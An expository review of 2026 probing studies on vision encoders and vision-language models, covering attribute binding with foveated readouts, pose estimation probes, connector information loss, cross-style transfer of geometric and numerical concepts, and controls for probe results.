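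The classifier probably counts colours and shapes. Every scene includes one to three objects with the target's colour and a different shape, and one to three with its shape and a different colour. The target's colour and shape therefore tend to be unusually common, which makes counting a good strategy. Adding decoys with the target's shape raised the plain average's accuracy by 28 points, while adding decoys with the other possible target shape lowered it by 25. The foveated readout's accuracy hardly changed with the mix of decoys. The swaps leave all the counts unchanged, so a classifier that only counts must give both pictures of a pair the same label and get one wrong.

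Michalkiewicz and colleagues attribute the failure of pooling to dilution. If an edit affects M of N patches, the average moves by only M/N of the mean change in those patches, or 1/81 for a target that covers 9 of 729 patches. The other objects still affect the average. To compare the two effects, the researchers divided the variation caused by changing the irrelevant objects by the squared change caused by editing the target. With SigLIP, this ratio was between 7 and 15 for the pooled vectors and about 0.3 for the foveated readout.

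Dilution is probably only part of the explanation, because a swap also changes a second object in roughly the opposite way. In the red and blue example, the two changes cancel exactly. A sensitive probe could amplify a diluted signal but could not recover a cancelled one. The results for the black shapes support cancellation as an explanation. In that task the edit changes only the target, so nothing cancels the change, and the pooled vectors did much better even though the target was only half as large. This comparison is rough, because the two tasks also differ in their number of labels and in other ways.

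### What the foveated readout found

The foveated readout can succeed without a special feature for red circles in the encoder, as long as colour and shape are readable at the same location. Its query can score target colours and target shapes separately, so a patch showing a red circle, which matches on both, outscores one showing a red star or a green circle.

The pixels of a red circle already contain its color and shape, so the result mainly shows that the encoder preserves local information through all its layers. Repeating the test on an encoder with random weights would show how much training contributed to the result.

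The photographs give weaker but more realistic evidence. A classifier given only the question got both answers in a pair right 2.3% of the time, and adding a pooled picture vector barely helped. With SigLIP, the foveated readout scored about four times as high as the pooled vectors and put most of its weight on about five of the 729 patches. It still failed on most pairs. Some of those failures occurred because many objects have several colours and the annotations contain errors.

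The oracle's score on the photographs is harder to interpret. The main text says the oracle averages the original patches inside the object's box, but the appendix describes cropping the box and enlarging it to the full input size. If the appendix is correct, the encoder had a much closer view of the object, and the oracle's 33% overstates what the original patches contain. This doesn't affect the comparison between the foveated and pooled readouts.

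### Measuring fingers and heads

Some probes estimate continuous quantities rather than the discrete labels involved in binding. Shkolnikov (2026) trained linear probes on frozen representations from fourteen models to estimate how far each finger of a hand is bent, using 6,400 photographs of hands for training and another 1,600 for testing.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Probe on the SigLIP 2 image encoder | 6.14° |
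| Probe on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model | 7.28° |
| The same model's text answer, with three examples in the prompt | 20.0° |
| The same model's text answer, with no examples | 39.3° |
| The same model's text answer after light fine-tuning on 2,000 images | 7.45° |

The paper's headline comparison, 6.1° for a probe and 20.0° through text, uses two different models. Within Qwen, the gap is 7.3° to 20.0°.

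Even that gap is a poor measure of how much information is lost in producing the text. The angles have a standard deviation of about 5° for the thumb and 13° to 16° for the other fingers. If they follow a bell curve, always guessing each finger's average, without using the picture, would give an error of about 10°, which is lower than the error of the text answers. The model may have reported a different angle from the one the dataset defines, whereas the probe learned that definition from thousands of examples. MediaPipe, a hand-tracking program, had an error of 16.3° on the same pictures, which is also worse than the constant guess. Shkolnikov notes that MediaPipe estimates depth from a single camera, which is less accurate than the dataset's measurements from several.

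After fine-tuning on 2,000 images, Qwen's text answers were nearly as accurate as the probe's. Shkolnikov concludes that the original model encoded the angles but had not learned to express them. That is plausible, but fine-tuning changed weights inside the model, so it could also have improved how the model processes the picture.

The probes also miss much of the variation in finger angles. The best one explained 56% of it, averaged over the fingers, and only 20% for the thumb. Probes on five encoders with different training methods all explained about 55%.

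The choice of readout made a large difference for head pose. A linear probe on the average of DINOv2's patches explained only 5% of the variation in how far a head tilts towards one shoulder. A probe that could weight the patches explained 78%, so the first probe missed most of the information about tilt in DINOv2's patches. In these photographs the head fills only part of the frame, so averaging mixes it with the background. Weighting the patches did not help on tightly cropped objects. The weighted probes have a slight advantage because Shkolnikov used the test set to decide when to stop training them, but this is unlikely to explain so large a gain.

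### Before and after the bridge to a language model

Vision-language models usually include a trained component, often called a connector or bridge, that converts an image encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. In *SAVERA*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared what probes could recover from the vectors entering and leaving a connector. Their system connects a frozen DINOv2 encoder to Vicuna-7B, a frozen language model. They trained the probes on 12,000 photographs and tested them on 5,000 others.

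Probes scored 76.1% on spatial relations before the bridge and 65.5% after it. On object recognition, they scored 66.6% before and 59.8% after. Features taken before the bridge also did better at counting, locating patches and identifying pictures with similar content.

The difference is in the expected direction, because the bridge receives only the visual features and its output can't contain more information about the picture than they do. The size of the difference is informative, but a probe can't show whether the bridge discarded the spatial information or converted it into a form that is harder for the probe to decode.

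Shen and colleagues also tested whether the original features help the system describe pictures. Their full system combines these features with the bridge's output and passes the result to the language model. Without the original features in this step, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the picture rose from 9.1% to 11.4%, and CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, fell from 0.562 to 0.540. The original features therefore contain something useful that the rest of the system doesn't supply, but it isn't clear from the captions whether this is spatial relations or something else.

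### The same property in a different kind of picture

A probe can do well on one kind of picture and fail when the same property appears in another. For example, Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues (2026) used *NoReGeo*, a set of simple geometry problems, to train linear probes on CLIP. The probes answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether three points lie on a line or whether an angle is a right angle. The researchers drew each problem in two styles, with complete figures and with only the labelled points.

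| Probe trained on | Tested on complete figures | Tested on points only |
|---|---|---|
| Complete figures | 92.6% | 61.4% |
| Points only | 49.2% | 72.9% |

Each probe did much worse on the drawing style it wasn't trained on, and the one trained on points did no better than guessing on complete figures. The probes had evidently learned features of a drawing style along with the geometry, or instead of it.

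A probe on the frozen encoder averages 92.6%, with 100% for right angles and 68% for perpendicular segments, two closely related properties. The paper describes the frozen-encoder probe as almost perfect, but the higher average of 97.4% comes from a version in which training also changed the encoder.

Vision-language models of the time did worse than the probes on some of these problems. On complete figures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 63% on the three tasks about parallel lines, perpendicular lines and right angles, while the probe averaged 84%. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered every question about points on a line and diameters of circles correctly. It has a different image encoder and was given no training examples, so the comparison can't show that it failed to use information it had.

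### Do two and three keep the same direction?

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) studied this kind of transfer across 46 image encoders and ten concepts. The change from two to three, for example, can appear in handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots or rendered spheres. The paper calls each kind of image a regime.

Within a regime, the researchers pair each image of two with an image of three, choosing the pairs so that the total distance between the paired representations is as small as possible. This should match a sloping 2 with a sloping 3, for example. Each pair gives a difference vector Δ, and the average of these vectors is the regime's direction v. The consistency score is the average of

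cos(Δ, v),

where v leaves out the pair being tested. To test transfer, they take v from one regime and Δ from another. As a baseline, they use differences between randomly paired images from all the regimes.

Tests within a regime yielded a direction more consistent than the baseline 99.1% of the time, compared with only 52.2% for tests across regimes, where results differed widely between concepts.

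| Change | Tests that found alignment across regimes |
|---|---|
| Dog to horse | 99.3% |
| Young to old | 94.6% |
| Clean to dirty | 51.8% |
| Two to three | 46.9% |
| Dry to wet | 18.3% |

Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that objects and ages transfer well because their visual cues stay the same. A horse has a similar shape in a photograph and a sketch, and faces and hands both wrinkle with age. The digit 3 and three raised fingers look much less alike.

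The within-regime test is easy to pass. If the pictures of three fingers were slightly brighter than those of two, the difference vectors would share a direction even if the encoder did not represent number. Such accidental differences are less likely to recur in digits, dots and spheres, so the results across regimes are better evidence about the concept. The percentages also depend on sample size. Most attributes had 30 images per regime and value, while the number tests had 100, so weak alignment was harder to detect for "dry to wet" than for "two to three".

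### Detectable alignment can still be weak

The paper calls a concept fragmented when its directions don't align across regimes. For the change from two to three, 8 of the 12 tests across regimes found no alignment in a vision transformer trained on labelled images. In CLIP, all 12 did. This doesn't mean CLIP has one direction for the change.

In CLIP, the published average cosine between the direction from dots and the differences between finger pictures is 0.11. For the direction from fingers, the average is 0.74 rather than 1 because individual pairs also differ in other ways. Dividing 0.11 by 0.74 gives an estimated cosine of about 0.15 between the two directions, an angle of about 81 degrees.

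| Encoder | Direction from | Tested on | Score | Score of the tested regime's own direction | Estimated cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Dots | Fingers | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| CLIP | Digits | Fingers | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| CLIP | Dots | Spheres | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| SigLIP | Dots | Fingers | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| SigLIP | Dots | Spheres | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

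The closest match is between dots and spheres. A third object adds a similar amount of visible material in both cases, so this match is weaker evidence of an abstract concept of three than a match between dots and digits would be.

For all ten concepts, encoders whose directions were more consistent within regimes also tended to have better alignment across them. CLIP and SigLIP generally did well, perhaps because captions use the same word for three dots and three fingers. But captions can't be the only cause. A masked autoencoder learns without captions, only by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and its clean-to-dirty direction from kitchens scored 0.57 on other rooms, compared with 0.25 for CLIP.

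### One word for several vectors

Fragmentation limits how well one vector can represent a word. Suppose a concept has m directions of equal length, with an average cosine of ρ between them. The single vector closest to all of them is their average, and its mean cosine with them is

√((1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m).

If the directions for digits and fingers are at right angles, the best single vector has a cosine of 0.71 with each. For CLIP's four kinds of number picture, ρ is about 0.29 by the estimate above, which gives a cosine of 0.68. If all four directions were at right angles, the cosine would be 0.5. The text embedding of "three" may have lower cosines than the best vector, because nothing ensures that it lies at the average of the directions.

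SpLiCE has one direction per word, so it may represent three raised fingers mainly through words such as "hand" and give "three" a small or zero coefficient. LAD fits a separate direction for each class, so one direction doesn't have to fit every use of a word, but "wet surface" could then refer to different directions in two classes. A sparse autoencoder could learn one direction for three dots and another for three fingers. Both might be named "three", just as two directions for different kinds of bridge were both named "bridge". An experimenter who deleted only one would leave the other in place, and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't depend on the concept.

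Fragmentation is different from the curvature described earlier, where concepts such as the days of the week form a loop. A concept can follow a curve and keep that same curve in every context.

Even weak alignment may be enough for classification. Sonthalia and colleagues used the direction from one regime to separate the two values in another, and found that accuracy was higher in encoders with better alignment. But they first estimated the new regime's midpoint from five pictures of each value. A user who has only a word's vector would not have that midpoint, and a threshold that works for dots could put every picture of a hand on the same side.

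### Controls for a successful probe

A probe can score well without reading the concept from the picture. If 70% of the answers in a test are "left", a probe that always predicts "left" scores 70%, so a score of 75% is only five points above that baseline. Retraining the probe on shuffled labels reveals the baseline, because shuffling breaks the connection between each representation and its label but keeps the number of examples and the frequency of each answer. It also exposes a flexible probe that scores well only because researchers tested it on its own training data.

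*Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) uses this control in a study of spatial reasoning. Its probe is a logistic classifier trained on 50 summary dimensions of the model's activations when it answers. With five-fold cross-validation, each probe is tested only on examples it was not trained on.

Shuffling the labels can't show where a probe's information came from. For the question "Is the cup above the table?", a model could guess "yes" from the words alone. A probe on its activations would read that guess and beat the shuffled-label baseline, because the labels do correlate with the activations. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* therefore adds five image controls that remove the visual information. If a probe stays accurate without that information, its accuracy is not evidence of vision. The question-only classifier in the study of foveated probes serves the same purpose.

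Neither control would have exposed the brightness problem in the finger pictures, because brightness is visible and correlates with the label. Exposing it requires pictures in which only the concept varies, or a test on a different kind of picture.

A probe may fail because it had too few training examples, or because the information is in an earlier layer or in patches that the readout averaged together. If an oracle that is given the location also fails, despite having enough training data, there is much stronger evidence that the encoder lacks the information.

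### Recoverable, used, and reachable by a word

CLIP is a clear case of a model that doesn't use information a probe can recover. The foveated readout labelled 99.2% of the pairs of coloured shapes correctly from CLIP's final patch vectors. But CLIP compares a picture with a caption using only its summary vector. Nothing in the model uses the final patch vectors, so replacing them all with zeros would leave every caption score unchanged. The information may have influenced the summary vector through earlier layers, but the summary vector's score of 8.7% suggests that little about binding reached it in an accessible form. The near-zero deletion score for LAD on a vision transformer had a related cause.

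Testing whether CLIP uses the information in the patches would require changing the patches in an earlier layer. For example, one could swap the red and blue components at the locations of the square and the circle, then check whether CLIP's relative scores for "a red square" and "a blue square" change.

A probe can find information in an image's vector even when the text encoder's vector for the matching words doesn't point to it. Suppose an image encoder represents a cat to the left of a dog as (1, 0.2) and a cat to the right of a dog as (1, −0.2). A probe that uses the sign of the second number is always right. But if the text encoder gives both captions the vector (1, 0), each picture matches both captions equally well, so comparing pictures with captions can't separate the two arrangements.

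Something like this seems to happen in CLIP. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), cited by Michalkiewicz and colleagues, found that CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings can each contain information about which attribute belongs to which object, but the cosine between them doesn't reflect it. In the photograph task, too, the foveated readout needed a linear map, trained on thousands of labelled questions, to turn the question's embedding into a useful query before comparing it with the patches.

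One can measure what a text readout misses by scoring the same images twice, once with a trained probe and once with the difference between the text embeddings of two contrasting phrases, which requires no training. If only the probe succeeds, the encoder has kept the distinction but the difference between the text embeddings doesn't capture it.
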